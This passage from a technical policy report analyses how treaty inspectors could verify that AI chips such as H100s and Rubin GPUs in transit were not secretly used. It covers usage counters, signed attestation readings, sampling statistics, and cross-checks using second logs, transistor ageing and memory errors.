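These figures are upper limits, and chips in transit would normally fall far short of them because they have no power, cooling or network. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and that a 12-metre container can hold and run about 100 of them. Anyone running the whole shipment would need a hundred such containers or a large building, and would have to install and repack everything within five days. Running a few chips separately on small jobs would be much easier.

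New products shorten the time between shipping chips and running them. NVIDIA has designed a container-sized data centre, the DSX Pod, that holds seven Vera Rubin racks and their networking, cooling and electrical equipment, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026). Foxconn will build the containers in Houston and test the computers before shipping them, with the first due in early 2027, according to 第一财经's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026).

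Seven racks hold 504 GPUs. At the rate used above, one container could reach 10^22 FLOP in 38 minutes and 10^24 FLOP in 63 hours. Judging by NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100 MW site, it would need roughly 1.3 MW, which a single large diesel generator can supply. NVIDIA expects installation to take at least 14 days on a prepared site, so a five-day detour would be too short for a normal installation, but a month out of sight would be long enough.

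### When a start counter is enough

A start counter is a simple way to show that nobody powered a chip on, provided that it rises before anything else can run. In effect, it rounds up and has an infinitely long tick, so even the shortest run raises it. If it has not risen, the chip has done no work, whatever the tick size of its other counters. A start counter would be enough for the 10,000 H100s, and it would require only one write per start.

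The chip must store the start of a session before it begins computing. If it stored the start 30 seconds later, somebody could cut the power after 29 seconds and leave no trace. Each such session would hide up to 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP across the shipment. An inspector at the first site must also see the chips lose power, to rule out that they ran on a battery throughout.

Once a start counter has risen, the inspector needs a counter of time or work to tell how long the chip ran. The size of that counter's tick therefore matters mainly when an agreement allows the chip to be powered on for some time without an inspector watching.

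Suppose the carrier may switch each chip on once, for ten minutes, to check it for damage. An hourly counter that rounds up adds one tick whether the session lasted ten minutes or sixty. In the extra 50 minutes that the counter can't rule out, 10,000 chips could perform 3 × 10^22 FLOP, three times the approval threshold. With one-minute ticks, a rise of ten means the session lasted at most ten minutes.

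Counting in seconds instead of minutes would gain almost nothing here, because the carrier could do 6 × 10^21 FLOP of secret work in the ten minutes permitted for testing. A tick of about a tenth of the permitted time is fine enough. Once the tick is that short, shortening the permitted time is more useful than shortening the tick further.

The treaty's exemption is a benchmark for how much hidden work is tolerable. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100s outside the monitored facilities, and in five days those can do about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Spread over 10,000 chips, that is eleven and a half minutes of running per chip. If a counter limits hidden running to less than that, the shipment adds no more unmonitored computing than one small legal cluster would. By this standard, one-minute ticks are good enough for this shipment, even if each chip has started several times.

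### Adding up the unverified chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting depends on showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. For chips in transit, the limit on hidden work gives the number of unverified chip-hours. Without counter readings, the five-day transfer adds 1.2 million, more than four times what a 10^24 FLOP run needs. If each chip may have had one hidden start, unchanged hourly counters that discard remainders reduce this to 10,000 chip-hours, and one-second counters reduce it to about three. An unchanged start counter, or any unchanged counter that rounds up, reduces it to zero.

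Scher and Thiergart think the argument is hard to make for a working data centre. One reason is that chips repeat some calculations to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when the hardware actually did 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could falsely claim to have repeated work and use the difference for an illicit run. In this example, the difference is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

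Scher and Thiergart expect less trouble from negative claims, which rule out a violation without establishing what the chips did instead. They give the example of a group of chips whose links to the outside are too slow for them to join a large training run. The claim that a chip did not run at all is even simpler, because there is no declared work to compare with the hardware's total. They also say that a chip without power is trivially useless for a violation.

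In a data centre, inspectors can check this from outside. Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with electricity meters on the equipment that distributes power to each server, and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. They point out that many counting methods may work, because chip-hours are a coarse measure that cloud companies already use for billing. The meters stay in the building when the chips leave, but a counter that travels with the chip can keep counting chip-hours during the journey.

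The account has to cover every shipment under an owner's control. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Suppose a tenth of these had to move into monitored facilities, and each chip had an hourly counter that discards remainders and made one hidden start. Together, the two million chips could hide about two million chip-hours, or 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP if all were H100s. Yet a shipment of 500 chips, judged alone, could hide only 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the approval threshold.

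No single owner controls all those chips, but several could cooperate. Shavit considers parties that each contribute a small share of their chips to a forbidden run. A verifier can allow for this by aiming to detect amounts well below the legal limit. Keeping the total for two million H100s below 10^22 FLOP, with one hidden start per chip, would require a tick of five seconds or less.

New chips also add to the total. NVIDIA now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, equivalent to 72,000 GPUs, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). If each rack took five days to reach its customer, about 12,000 GPUs would be in transit at any moment. Together they could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. This is also an upper bound, because the GPUs are spread across many vehicles, but it shows why the first journey from the factory matters as much as later transfers. The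 draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of new chips until somebody installs them in a declared facility.

### Lower thresholds and better algorithms

For counters that discard partial ticks, the longest acceptable tick is

*τ* = *H* / (*N* × *R* × *n*)

where *H* is the most hidden work that an agreement can tolerate and *n* is the number of starts per chip. If *H* falls by half, so does the tick.

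The treaty drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their bans at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. It would take 10,000 H100s more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. In a five-day gap without any counters, those chips could do less than half a percent of the computation needed to reach the limit in the most permissive drafts. The same gap is long enough for them to exceed every limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

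Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only about 4 × 10^21 in five years. Chips are also getting faster, with a roughly ninefold gain from the H100 to Rubin in about four years, or 1.7-fold a year. If both trends continued, the work hidden in one tick would become about five times as useful each year. A counter that ticks hourly and is just good enough today would have to tick about once a second in five years.

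Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues mention an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result about sevenfold on its own. After a discovery like that, an agreement can quickly lower its thresholds, but it can't so easily change a tick built into millions of chips. This is a strong reason to prefer counters that round up, because an unchanged reading then rules out all work, however little a dangerous model comes to need.

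For such counters, a lower threshold mainly increases the number of shipments that need a reading. In five days, 24 H100s or three Rubin GPUs could reach 10^22 FLOP, and 265 Rubin GPUs, fewer than four racks, could reach 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten find no particular cluster size at which chip tracking stops working. The same should be true of counters. Each chip has its own, so a reading is as informative for a shipment of three GPUs as for one of ten thousand.

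## How would an inspector take and judge a reading?

An inspector needs a signed usage count from the start and end of the journey, and a record of how long the chip had power while somebody was watching. The signature has to cover the count itself. NVIDIA's current chips can sign a statement about their identity and firmware, but it contains no usage count, so the full procedure would require adding one. Inspectors would not always have to read every chip, because a few hundred random readings, or even a dozen, can reveal a large violation in a large shipment.

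### From site A to site B

Take again the H100 that leaves site A with its power-on meter at 6,000 minutes and its start counter at 12.

1. The inspector at site A looks the chip up in the treaty's register. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party updates its register at least every 90 days.
2. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with its identity and its counts, and the inspector notes the time.
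3. The operator shuts the chip down and cuts the power, and the inspector notes the time again.
4. The chip travels to site B.
5. A second inspector notes when the power comes on, sends a new random number and receives a second signed reading.
6. The inspectors check that both readings came from the same chip, and subtract.

The unexplained running time is

*U* = (*C*_B − *C*_A) − (*t*_off − *t*_A) − (*t*_B − *t*_on)

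where *C*_A and *C*_B are the two counts, *t*_A and *t*_B are the times of the readings, and *t*_off and *t*_on are the times when the power went off at site A and came on at site B. Suppose the chip stays on for three minutes after the first reading and for five minutes before the second. A count of 6,008 at site B then means no unexplained use, and 6,128 means two hours. The start counter should have risen by exactly one.

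A difference of a minute may only be rounding. A clearly negative *U* is a warning sign because the counter has either lost time or gone backwards, and either way it could also have missed some use.

H100s usually sit eight to a server, so inspectors can't easily move each one to their own test bench. The reading will probably pass through the owner's computer instead. This is acceptable if the reading is signed, because the computer can block it but can't change the number without making the signature invalid.

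### How an H100 proves which chip it is

NVIDIA designed the H100's attestation for customers who rent a GPU in someone else's data centre and want to check it before sending it their data. An inspector has much the same problem. Nertney describes how the attestation works. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into fuses in each chip, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. To check a chip, a verifier (the customer or their software) generates a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU puts the nonce into its attestation report and signs the report with an attestation key, which it generates at each full reset. A certificate signed with the identity key vouches for the attestation key, and further certificates link the identity key to NVIDIA.

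The verifier then checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate. Finally, it compares the chip's measurements (short fingerprints of its firmware and settings) with reference values from NVIDIA.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted this exchange on an H100 and found a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU, and the other three, including the root certificate on which the rest depend, come from the driver on the host computer. A dishonest driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces it with its own copy, which an inspector would have to bring.

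NVIDIA expects most customers to use its online service for these checks, but it also supports local checks at sites without a network connection. A local list of revoked certificates may be out of date, so inspectors could update theirs before each visit.

The nonce prevents the owner from replaying an old answer, but only if the owner doesn't learn it in advance. Suppose an inspector emails the nonce the evening before a visit. The owner could have the chip sign its low count straight away, use the chip overnight and present the signed answer in the morning. The inspector should therefore generate the nonce on their own device once the chip is in front of them.

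Even a fresh signature shows only which chip answered, not where it is. An operator could install a dummy at site B and forward the nonce to the real H100 in another building. The H100's count would still reveal any earlier use, but the inspector would wrongly record that the chip had arrived at site B. Disconnecting the server from every network during the reading prevents the easiest version of this trick.

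### The signed report has no usage count

Gu and colleagues found that the H100's attestation report has two main parts. One is a set of 64 records, each with a hash (a fingerprint computed from data) of an item such as firmware or a configuration. The other is a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's verification tools produce from this report. In version 3.0, they include the chip's model and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is on, whether the nonce matches and whether the certificates are valid. None of the results covers power-on hours, start-ups or work done.

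A running total is unlikely to be hidden among the 64 records either, because the verifier compares the hashes with fixed lists of allowed values. A total that differs from chip to chip and keeps rising would soon fail to match.

NVIDIA's management library fetches the black box's run time separately from the attestation report, without a nonce or a signature. An owner could therefore give an inspector a genuine report and an invented run time, and the inspector could not use the report to detect the false figure.

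To close this gap, the chip would have to sign the nonce, its identity and its counts in a single message. If it signed the counts without the nonce, the owner could present last week's count with today's proof of identity. The message should contain the counts as plain numbers, because inspectors have to subtract one reading from another and cannot do that with hashes.

### Reading a chip means running it

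If 10,000 H100s each need ten minutes of power for a reading, they run for about 1,700 chip-hours in total. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that is enough for 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 60% of the draft treaty's approval threshold. Chips already working in a monitored facility don't need an extra start for the first reading. If the chips come out of storage and need ten minutes for both the first and last readings, the total is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

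One solution is for inspectors to control what the chips run. They could start each server from a read-only drive that both sides had examined, with the owner's drives removed and the network cables unplugged. The GPUs would then have power but no model to train, no data to train it on and nowhere to save a result. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers. Reading two servers at a time would keep the number of powered GPUs at 16, the most that the treaty lets anyone hold without monitoring, but it would take 104 hours. Reading forty at a time would take under six hours, but 320 GPUs would be running at once, so keeping the servers disconnected from each other would matter more.

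Another solution is for the parties to declare an allowance of, say, ten minutes per reading, and for inspectors to ignore any rise up to that amount. This needs fewer people, but it also lets the chips do other work for up to ten minutes. If a reading takes seven minutes, the three spare minutes add up to 500 chip-hours across the shipment, enough for 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Subtracting the logged length of each start is better than subtracting a flat allowance. Some servers will fail to start the first time, so the rules should permit retries if the operator reports each one when it happens, not after the inspector has found an extra start.

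The best solution would be a read-out port with its own power supply. The chip in a passport similarly draws the little power it needs from the reader. A similar circuit on an accelerator could sign the stored count while the arithmetic units stayed off. Taking a reading would then not raise the count on an unused chip, and inspectors would not have to subtract that increase. The port should carry only about a watt, so that nobody could use it to run a 700-watt processor.

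Some of the necessary parts exist, such as the management controller's own link to the GPU. On NVIDIA's BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 network devices, attestation already uses standard messages that usually pass between the device and this controller. But the device being checked presumably has to be running. Gu and colleagues report that only one small security processor inside the H100 GPU can use the identity key. Designers would have to let that processor run while the rest of the chip was off, or give the port its own key.

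### Innocent mismatches

If one chip in a thousand gave a reading that looked wrong even though its owner had not cheated, a shipment of 10,000 would produce about ten false alarms. Inspectors therefore need agreed ways to settle them. They should also require evidence beyond the owner's word for each explanation, or cheats will use the same explanations as excuses.

| Innocent cause | What the inspector sees | How to resolve it |
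|---|---|---|
| Crash or power cut before the counter saved | A count that is too low | Add the time that the counter may have lost to the unverified total |
| Firmware or driver update | The right chip, but different versions and measurements | Repeat the reading with the versions used at site A |
| Memory repair | The right chip, but measurements that don't match the reference values | Repeat with a current driver, and check the date of the repair |
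| Replaced board | The right chip, but a new serial number and a different board count | Read the old board too; without it, treat the whole interval as unverified |
| Dead chip | No reading | Try the chip in another server, then treat the whole interval as unverified |

A crash can hide real use because the count restarts from its last saved value. Suppose the live count is 6,000 minutes when the inspector reads it, but the last saved count is 5,990. If the power then fails, somebody could run the chip for ten minutes in transit, and the count would only return to 6,000. The inspector can prevent this by waiting for a save before the operator cuts the power. At site A, the inspector could already check for that save using the black box's last save time, although NVIDIA's library reports that time unsigned too.

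A driver update can change a chip's firmware measurements even if nobody has touched the chip. According to Gu and colleagues, some of the GPU's firmware comes bundled with the driver, which loads it at each start. If site B has a newer driver than site A, the measurements may differ, and so may the attestation key, which the chip derives partly from them. Inspectors should therefore match the identity key, which never changes, and both sites should use the same driver. Other firmware is stored on the board, and a change to it means somebody powered the board to install it. If that happened in transit, the start counter should have risen.

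Memory repairs have caused false alarms. On certain GPUs of the H100's generation, NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by burning fuses, to avoid replacing the GPU. This changes the measurements that attestation checks. Drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the change, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation even though nobody had tampered with them. NVIDIA told customers to update the driver, and to show its advisory to their security teams if a GPU failed before the update.

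An inspector could accept that explanation if the repair took place before the first reading. If the measurements at site A showed no repair and those at site B did, somebody must have worked on the chip between the two readings, so even if the repair was genuine, the chip did not sit unused in its crate the whole time.

Replacing a board is a problem mainly when the counter is on the board. If technicians replace boards only in monitored facilities, with readings of the old and new boards each time, inspectors can carry the old total forward. If someone replaces a board in transit, later readings can't fill the gap in the usage record.

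### A chip that cannot be read

NVIDIA's library returns the error "GPU is lost" when a GPU has lost its connection to the host or is inaccessible for another reason. The cause may be a loose connector, a failed power supply or a dead processor. An inspector should first move the GPU to a server known to work.

If that fails, the inspector can't count the chip as unused. Otherwise, anyone could run a chip for the whole journey and then break it, or break only its counter. Scher and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $31,000 in 2025. Sacrificing the 24 H100s needed to perform 10^22 FLOP in five days would therefore cost about $750,000, which is not much for a state.

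An unreadable chip can be evidence of use. Suppose the inspector starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a particular chip was used. If a cheat would always break a used chip, and only 0.5% of unused chips fail in transit, that chance rises to 67% when the chip arrives dead. A batch of failures would be more suspicious, unless a dropped pallet or a flooded container explained it.

The cautious rule is to assume that an unreadable chip ran at full speed for the entire interval. For an H100 on a five-day journey, that is 120 chip-hours. If 50 of the 10,000 chips arrive dead, they add 6,000 unverified chip-hours, enough for 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The owner may have done nothing wrong, but the inspectors can't rule out a run that needed approval. They could reduce the unverified chip-hours by sending some of the dead chips to a laboratory. If a counter stores its count in fuses, the fuses should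 keep their state after the rest of the chip has failed.

The draft by Scher and colleagues treats broken chips as functional until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction, and it bans the resale of their parts without permission. This prevents anyone from keeping a working chip by claiming that it is broken. But destroying a chip doesn't show what it did on the journey, and it erases the count, so inspectors should try to recover the count before the chip is destroyed.

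### How many chips to read

If somebody used a fraction *p* of the chips, and the inspector reads *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one used chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of checking at least one used chip, the inspector needs about 300 readings if somebody used 1% of the chips, and 59 if somebody used 5%. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the shipment, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sampling also reduces the time chips spend running. At ten minutes each, 300 readings take 50 chip-hours, while reading all 10,000 chips would take about 1,700.

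The smallest fraction of used chips that an inspector needs to detect depends on what the agreement forbids. At the rate used here, an H100 can do at most 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP in five days, so a large violation in that time needs many chips. The table gives the sample size for a shipment of 10,000 chips.

| Work to detect | Fewest H100s that could do it in five days | Random readings for a 95% chance |
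|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2,315 | 12 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 232 | about 130 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | about 1,170 |

A dozen readings are enough to detect a run at the level the draft treaty bans. A cheat who spread the work over more chips would be easier to catch, if the counters register short sessions.

Inspections can catch small violations even when they are spread over many shipments. Suppose a state uses only 20 chips in each of 200 such shipments, which together are enough for 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Twelve readings per shipment would have only about a 2% chance of finding a used chip in any one shipment, but about a 99% chance of finding at least one across all 200, although the discovery may come late.

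The calculation assumes that the chips are chosen at random. The inspector should pick them from the register after the shipment has arrived, so that the owner can't prepare them. Each reading should also come from a different server, because a cheat would probably use whole servers. Reading all eight GPUs in 38 servers gives about 300 readings, but if the cheat used 1% of the servers, the chance of finding one of them is only about 32%. If a selected chip can't be read, the inspector must not read its neighbour instead, or a cheat could avoid detection by disabling every used chip that was selected.

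The calculation also assumes that a used chip's counter always shows the use. If a cheat can lower the count on half of the used chips, the inspector needs about twice as many readings. If the cheat can lower it on all of them, the readings won't reveal any use, whether the inspector checks twelve chips or the whole shipment.

Inspectors should read every chip when even one matters, such as when they have to confirm that each chip in the register has arrived. To have a 95% chance of finding a single used or substituted chip among 10,000, they would need 9,500 readings. Sampling is also less useful for faster chips, because fewer of them are needed for a given workload. Three Rubin GPUs can reach 10^22 FLOP in five days, and having the same chance of finding at least one of them in a shipment of 10,000 would take about 6,300 readings, so it makes more sense to read them all. Inspectors should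 also read every chip whenever a sample turns up a used one, because one used chip shows that a violation took place but not how large it was.

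## Can other traces of use expose an altered counter?

Other traces can sometimes expose an altered counter, because someone who lowers a chip's usage count may overlook a second log, a memory repair or the hour meter of a drive in the same server. Buyers of hard drives uncovered a large fraud this way in 2025, but the fraudsters then began to alter the second log too. Physical wear is harder to reverse than a number in memory is to change, but it shows years of use much better than hours. If a four-year-old H100 ran for two hours between site A and site B, the added wear on its transistors would probably be undetectable. Memory errors added up over a large shipment could reveal more.

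### Used hard drives sold as new

A hard drive records its total powered-on hours in its SMART log, a standard set of health records that the owner can read. In January 2025, a reader of the German technology site heise online bought two supposedly new Seagate server drives whose SMART logs looked normal. The buyer then read a second log, which Seagate calls FARM (Field Accessible Reliability Metrics), and found that the drives had already run for 10,000 and 15,000 hours. Replacements from another dealer had run for 22,000 hours, according to heise online's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*. Seagate confirmed to the site that SMART values can be reset and said that the FARM hours were probably correct.

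Other buyers then checked their own drives. heise online's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks* describes about 50 cases in which the SMART logs showed only a few hours of use. Most of the FARM logs showed between 15,000 and 36,000 hours, and two showed 50,000, which is more than five and a half years of continuous running. By the time heise online published *Hard disk fraud*, almost 200 readers had come forward, and their drives had run for about 25,000 hours on average. The site suspected that many of the drives came from Chinese operators who had used them to earn Chia, a cryptocurrency that rewards people for setting aside storage space, until it stopped being profitable. In *The second-hand hard drive market* (2025), Seagate says that it probably sold the drives new to business customers, and that somebody further along the second-hand trade passed them off as unused.

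The second log soon became unreliable. heise online's *Even more sophisticated* reported that fraudsters had apparently managed to change the FARM hours as well, at first on 20-terabyte drives, so the two logs matched but were both wrong. Seagate explained that FARM draws on several other internal logs, so clearing one of those affects it. The drives still kept separate running times for their individual heads, the parts that read and write each disk surface, and these times showed that the drives had been used.

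Checking the head times could also mislead buyers, because a popular program for reading the logs mistakenly showed the times in seconds. A drive that had run for five hours would display 18,000, and a buyer who took that for hours could have accused an honest dealer.

In May 2025, Malaysian officials and Seagate's security staff raided a workshop near Kuala Lumpur and seized almost 700 Seagate drives. They also found drives from Western Digital and Toshiba. According to heise online's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives*, the fraud is harder to prove for those two makes because their drives have no second record comparable to Seagate's.

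The start of this affair is encouraging for a chip inspector, because a conflict between two logs that should agree probably means somebody has altered one of them. The higher figure is normally the true one, since a seller gains nothing by adding hours. Official refurbishment doesn't explain such a conflict, because Seagate resets both logs when it refurbishes a drive and sells it as recertified.

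But once the check was public, the fraudsters had a reason to defeat it, and matching logs became much weaker evidence that a drive was new. States would help negotiate a treaty's inspection procedures, so they would know about every check and could prepare for years.

A second record also adds little if it depends on the first. If a cheat has an even chance of altering each of two independent records, the chance of altering both is one in four. If both records draw on the same stored data, it could still be one in two. On an NVIDIA board, the run time and the lifetime error counts are both in the InfoROM, so anyone who can rewrite that memory may be able to change both. A count in fuses on the compute die and a count in flash on the board would make a better pair, because write access to the flash doesn't help anyone restore a burned fuse.

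An altered counter can also conflict with a record of a different quantity. Suppose a future board kept a lifetime energy total as well as its run time. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so a board with a total of 5,000 kilowatt-hours must have run for at least 7,100 hours. If its run-time counter reads only 100 hours, at least one of the two figures is false.

### How use slows a transistor

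A microprocessor has no convenient gauge of wear like a car's odometer (Keane and Kim, *Transistor Aging*, 2011), but its transistors still wear. A transistor is a switch controlled by the voltage on its gate, an electrode on top of a very thin insulating layer. While that voltage is on, charge gradually builds up in or beside the insulation. The transistor then needs a higher voltage to switch, carries less current and switches more slowly.

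Engineers call this effect bias temperature instability, because voltage ("bias") and heat both speed it up. In a second effect, hot-carrier injection, energetic electrons damage the insulation. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) lists both among the ageing processes that have become major threats to reliability as transistors have shrunk.

A ring oscillator turns this slowing into a number. It is a loop with an odd number of inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Because the number is odd, the loop never settles, and a signal keeps travelling round it. With *n* inverters that each take a time *d* to switch, the frequency is

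*f* = 1 / (2 × *n* × *d*)

so if the inverters become 1% slower, the frequency falls by about 1%.

A single oscillator is a poor measure of a chip's use, because it could be slow from wear or from the way it was manufactured. In a patent application, *Detection of Recovered Integrated Circuits*, Tehranipoor's research group simulated 1,000 copies of an oscillator. Manufacturing differences alone changed the frequency by as much as 20%, while a year of use slowed it by about 8%.

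The usual solution is to put two matched oscillators next to each other. The stressed oscillator has power whenever the chip is on, and the reference oscillator has power only during a measurement. Heat and changes in the supply voltage affect both in nearly the same way, so a growing gap between them mostly reflects ageing. In the patent application's design, nobody can switch on the reference oscillator alone, so a cheat can't age it to close the gap.

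The gap is small, so it takes a sensitive method to measure it. Chris Kim and colleagues used the beat between the two signals in a circuit they called the silicon odometer. If one oscillator runs at 64 cycles a second and the other at 63, they come back into step once a second. The circuit counts how many cycles of the reference oscillator pass between two such moments:

*N* = *f*_ref / (*f*_ref − *f*_stressed)

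If the stressed oscillator is 1% slower than the reference, *N* is 100. If it slows by another 0.01% of the reference frequency, *N* falls to 99, so counting to 100 is enough to detect that change.

### What experiments have detected

Zhang and Tehranipoor showed on 90-nanometre test chips that a pair of oscillators can distinguish used chips from new ones. Tehranipoor and colleagues then improved the sensor by keeping the stressed transistors under constant voltage, because transistors in a running oscillator partly recover during half of each cycle. In simulations, this version detected three days of use, with error rates of around half a percent under mild manufacturing variation and 10% under severe variation. Designs with several pairs detected two hours of use with error rates below 1%.

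An inspector would like to detect two hours of use, but the simulated chips were new beforehand. The simulations also did not allow for recovery while a chip is switched off.

The group's path-delay test needs no added sensor because it measures how long signals take to pass through a chip's ordinary circuits. The researchers simulated 300 copies of each of three test circuits and timed 100 signal paths in each. For one of these circuits, their better method detected use in between 73% and 100% of chips with a month's use, depending on manufacturing variation, and in all chips with a year's use. In principle this could work on H100s that customers already own, but inspectors would need timing data from NVIDIA and a way to run the test.

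*Silicon Dating* (2020) describes a method that also works on existing chips, using SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. When power comes on, each SRAM cell settles to a 0 or a 1 depending on a slight imbalance between its transistors. Software tends to keep certain values in the same cells for a long time, which ages the cells unevenly and biases this start-up pattern. On a Texas Instruments microcontroller, the method was right 72.9% of the time without knowledge of the program the chip had run. That error rate is too high to support an accusation, although knowing the program improves the accuracy.

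The work described so far relied on simulations, test chips or artificially fast ageing. IBM collected data from servers in ordinary use, which is closer to what an inspector would face. *A Built-In BTI Monitor for Long-Term Data Collection in IBM Microprocessors* (Lu and Jenkins, 2012) describes pairs of oscillators in the company's z196 servers. Each processor chip had five monitors, which the server read once a week for about half a millisecond. At that rate, a reference oscillator would run for 0.26 seconds in ten years.

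Lu and Jenkins took 50 readings in quick succession to test precision. The frequency of either oscillator alone varied by about 0.6%, probably because of small changes in voltage, but the ratio of the two frequencies had a standard deviation of only 0.015%. They then followed two customers' systems for more than 500 days and saw the stressed oscillators gradually slow in both.

Another approach is to make part of the chip age on purpose. Carnegie Mellon University ran a project on "secure chip odometers" from 2014 to 2017. Its aims, according to CPS-VO's *Combatting Integrated Circuit Counterfeiting Using Secure Chip Odometers*, were to find the most accurate ageing effect, study attacks on the odometers and build test chips. *Secure chip odometers using intentional controlled aging* (Akkaya, Erbagci and Mai, 2018) also covers deliberate ageing. A circuit built only to age can run under harsher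 conditions than the rest of the processor, so each hour of use can age it more.

### Two more hours on a four-year-old chip

Transistors slow quickly at first and then more gradually. Lu and Jenkins fitted their measurements with a power law in which the slowdown is proportional to *t*^0.174, where *t* is the running time. Under this fit, doubling the running time increases the slowdown by only 13%. They caution that other exponents fit almost as well, because the chips had already aged by an unknown amount during factory testing.

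The table applies this law to an imaginary chip whose stressed oscillator is 3% slower after four years of continuous running, and shows how much more the oscillator slows with further use.

| Running time so far | Two more hours | One more day | Ten more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55% | 0.84% | 1.3% |
| One month | 0.0007% | 0.009% | 0.08% |
| One year | 0.00009% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Four years | 0.00003% | 0.0004% | 0.004% |

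On a new chip, two hours of use would produce a change clearly above IBM's measurement noise of 0.015%, but on a four-year-old chip the change would be 500 times smaller than the noise. Even ten days of continuous running would change the older chip by only about a quarter of the noise in a single reading.

Averaging repeated readings could reduce the noise. If the errors were independent, about 140 readings at each site would make the ten-day change just about detectable. But some errors are the same in every reading at a site, and averaging doesn't remove them. In a laboratory test, Lu and Jenkins varied the supply voltage by 50 millivolts in each direction, and comparing the two oscillators reduced the effect to less than 0.1%. That is accurate enough for studying reliability, but 0.1% is 28 times the change an inspector would be looking for.

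### Heat, rest and differences between chips

One of IBM's two systems ran about 13 degrees Celsius hotter than the other, at a voltage about 80 millivolts higher, and its oscillators slowed faster. The same slowdown can therefore come from a short time at high temperature or a longer time at a lower one.

Chips also age at different rates under identical conditions. In the Tehranipoor group's simulation, a year of use slowed the oscillators by between 7.4% and 8.6%. Because ageing is so gradual, small differences in slowdown correspond to large differences in time. With IBM's exponent, an inspector who relied on the average rate would estimate that the most slowed chip had run 2.4 times as long as the least slowed, although both had run for a year.

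These differences matter less to an inspector than to a buyer of second-hand chips, who usually has no earlier measurement. An inspector can measure the same chip at site A and site B and only needs to know whether it has aged in between.

Recovery is a more serious problem. When a transistor loses power, some of the charge in its insulation leaks away and the transistor speeds up again. This begins within a fraction of a second and continues for a long time. An H100 that spent ten days in a crate should therefore arrive with a slightly smaller gap between its oscillators than it had at site A. If somebody ran it for two hours on the second day, the eight days of rest that followed could easily hide the slight ageing this caused.

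Damage from hot carriers does not heal when the power goes off, although heat can partly repair it. This damage would therefore be a better basis for a sensor on chips stored for long periods.

Comparing whole shipments would help detect a large violation. If inspectors measured 10,000 chips at both sites, the random noise in the average change would be a hundred times smaller than for one chip. A ten-day run on every chip might then be visible, but a run on 24 chips would be too small to see in the average. Inspectors would also need to know how much recovery to expect, because every chip in an honest shipment would have recovered a little.

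A better design might use a fresh oscillator pair for each journey. The chip would carry many unused pairs, and the inspector at site A would permanently activate one by burning a fuse. IBM's whole monitor, with several oscillators, measured 40 by 60 micrometres. A thousand of them would take up 2.4 square millimetres, or 0.3% of an H100. Under the power law above, ten minutes of declared running would slow a fresh oscillator by about 0.36%, and two more hours of secret running would increase that to 0.56%. The difference is about 13 times IBM's measurement noise. Recovery could still hide some of the slowing, so engineers would have to test the design with days of rest after each run.

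All these calculations use figures from IBM's 45-nanometre chips. An H100 has much smaller transistors with a different shape and runs at different voltages and temperatures, so it could age faster or slower. An engineer could measure how fast H100s age by running a few dozen for different lengths of time, letting them rest, and comparing signal delays before and after. Until inspectors have such figures for the chips they are checking, they should use silicon ageing only to expose a counter that is wrong by months or years.

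### Memory errors across a whole shipment

A single H100's error count is weak evidence about a few hours of use, but errors add up across a shipment. If a chip logs one error per month of running, or one per 720 chip-hours, as assumed earlier, the expected number of new errors depends only on the total chip-hours. Running 24 chips for five days would therefore be expected to produce about as many errors as running 10,000 chips for 17 minutes.

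A run of 10^22 FLOP, or about 2,800 chip-hours, would cause about four errors, a run of 10^23 FLOP about 39, and a run of 10^24 FLOP about 390. If all the run-time counters indicated that the chips had stayed off, several hundred new errors would be very hard to explain.

Honest shipments produce some errors too. Powering 10,000 chips for ten minutes each to read them would cause two or three. A secret run of 10^22 FLOP would bring the expected total to about six, but an honest shipment would have six or more errors about 3% of the time. Six errors would therefore justify little more than further questions, while forty would be much stronger evidence of secret use.

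Real errors are also less evenly spread than this calculation assumes, because a few faulty chips tend to cause many of them. Inspectors should count the chips with new errors as well as the total number of new errors. They would also have to measure the true error rate in a monitored facility, since one per month is only an assumption. The method would not catch a cheat who rewrites the InfoROM to restore the error counts along with the run time.

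### Hour meters in neighbouring parts

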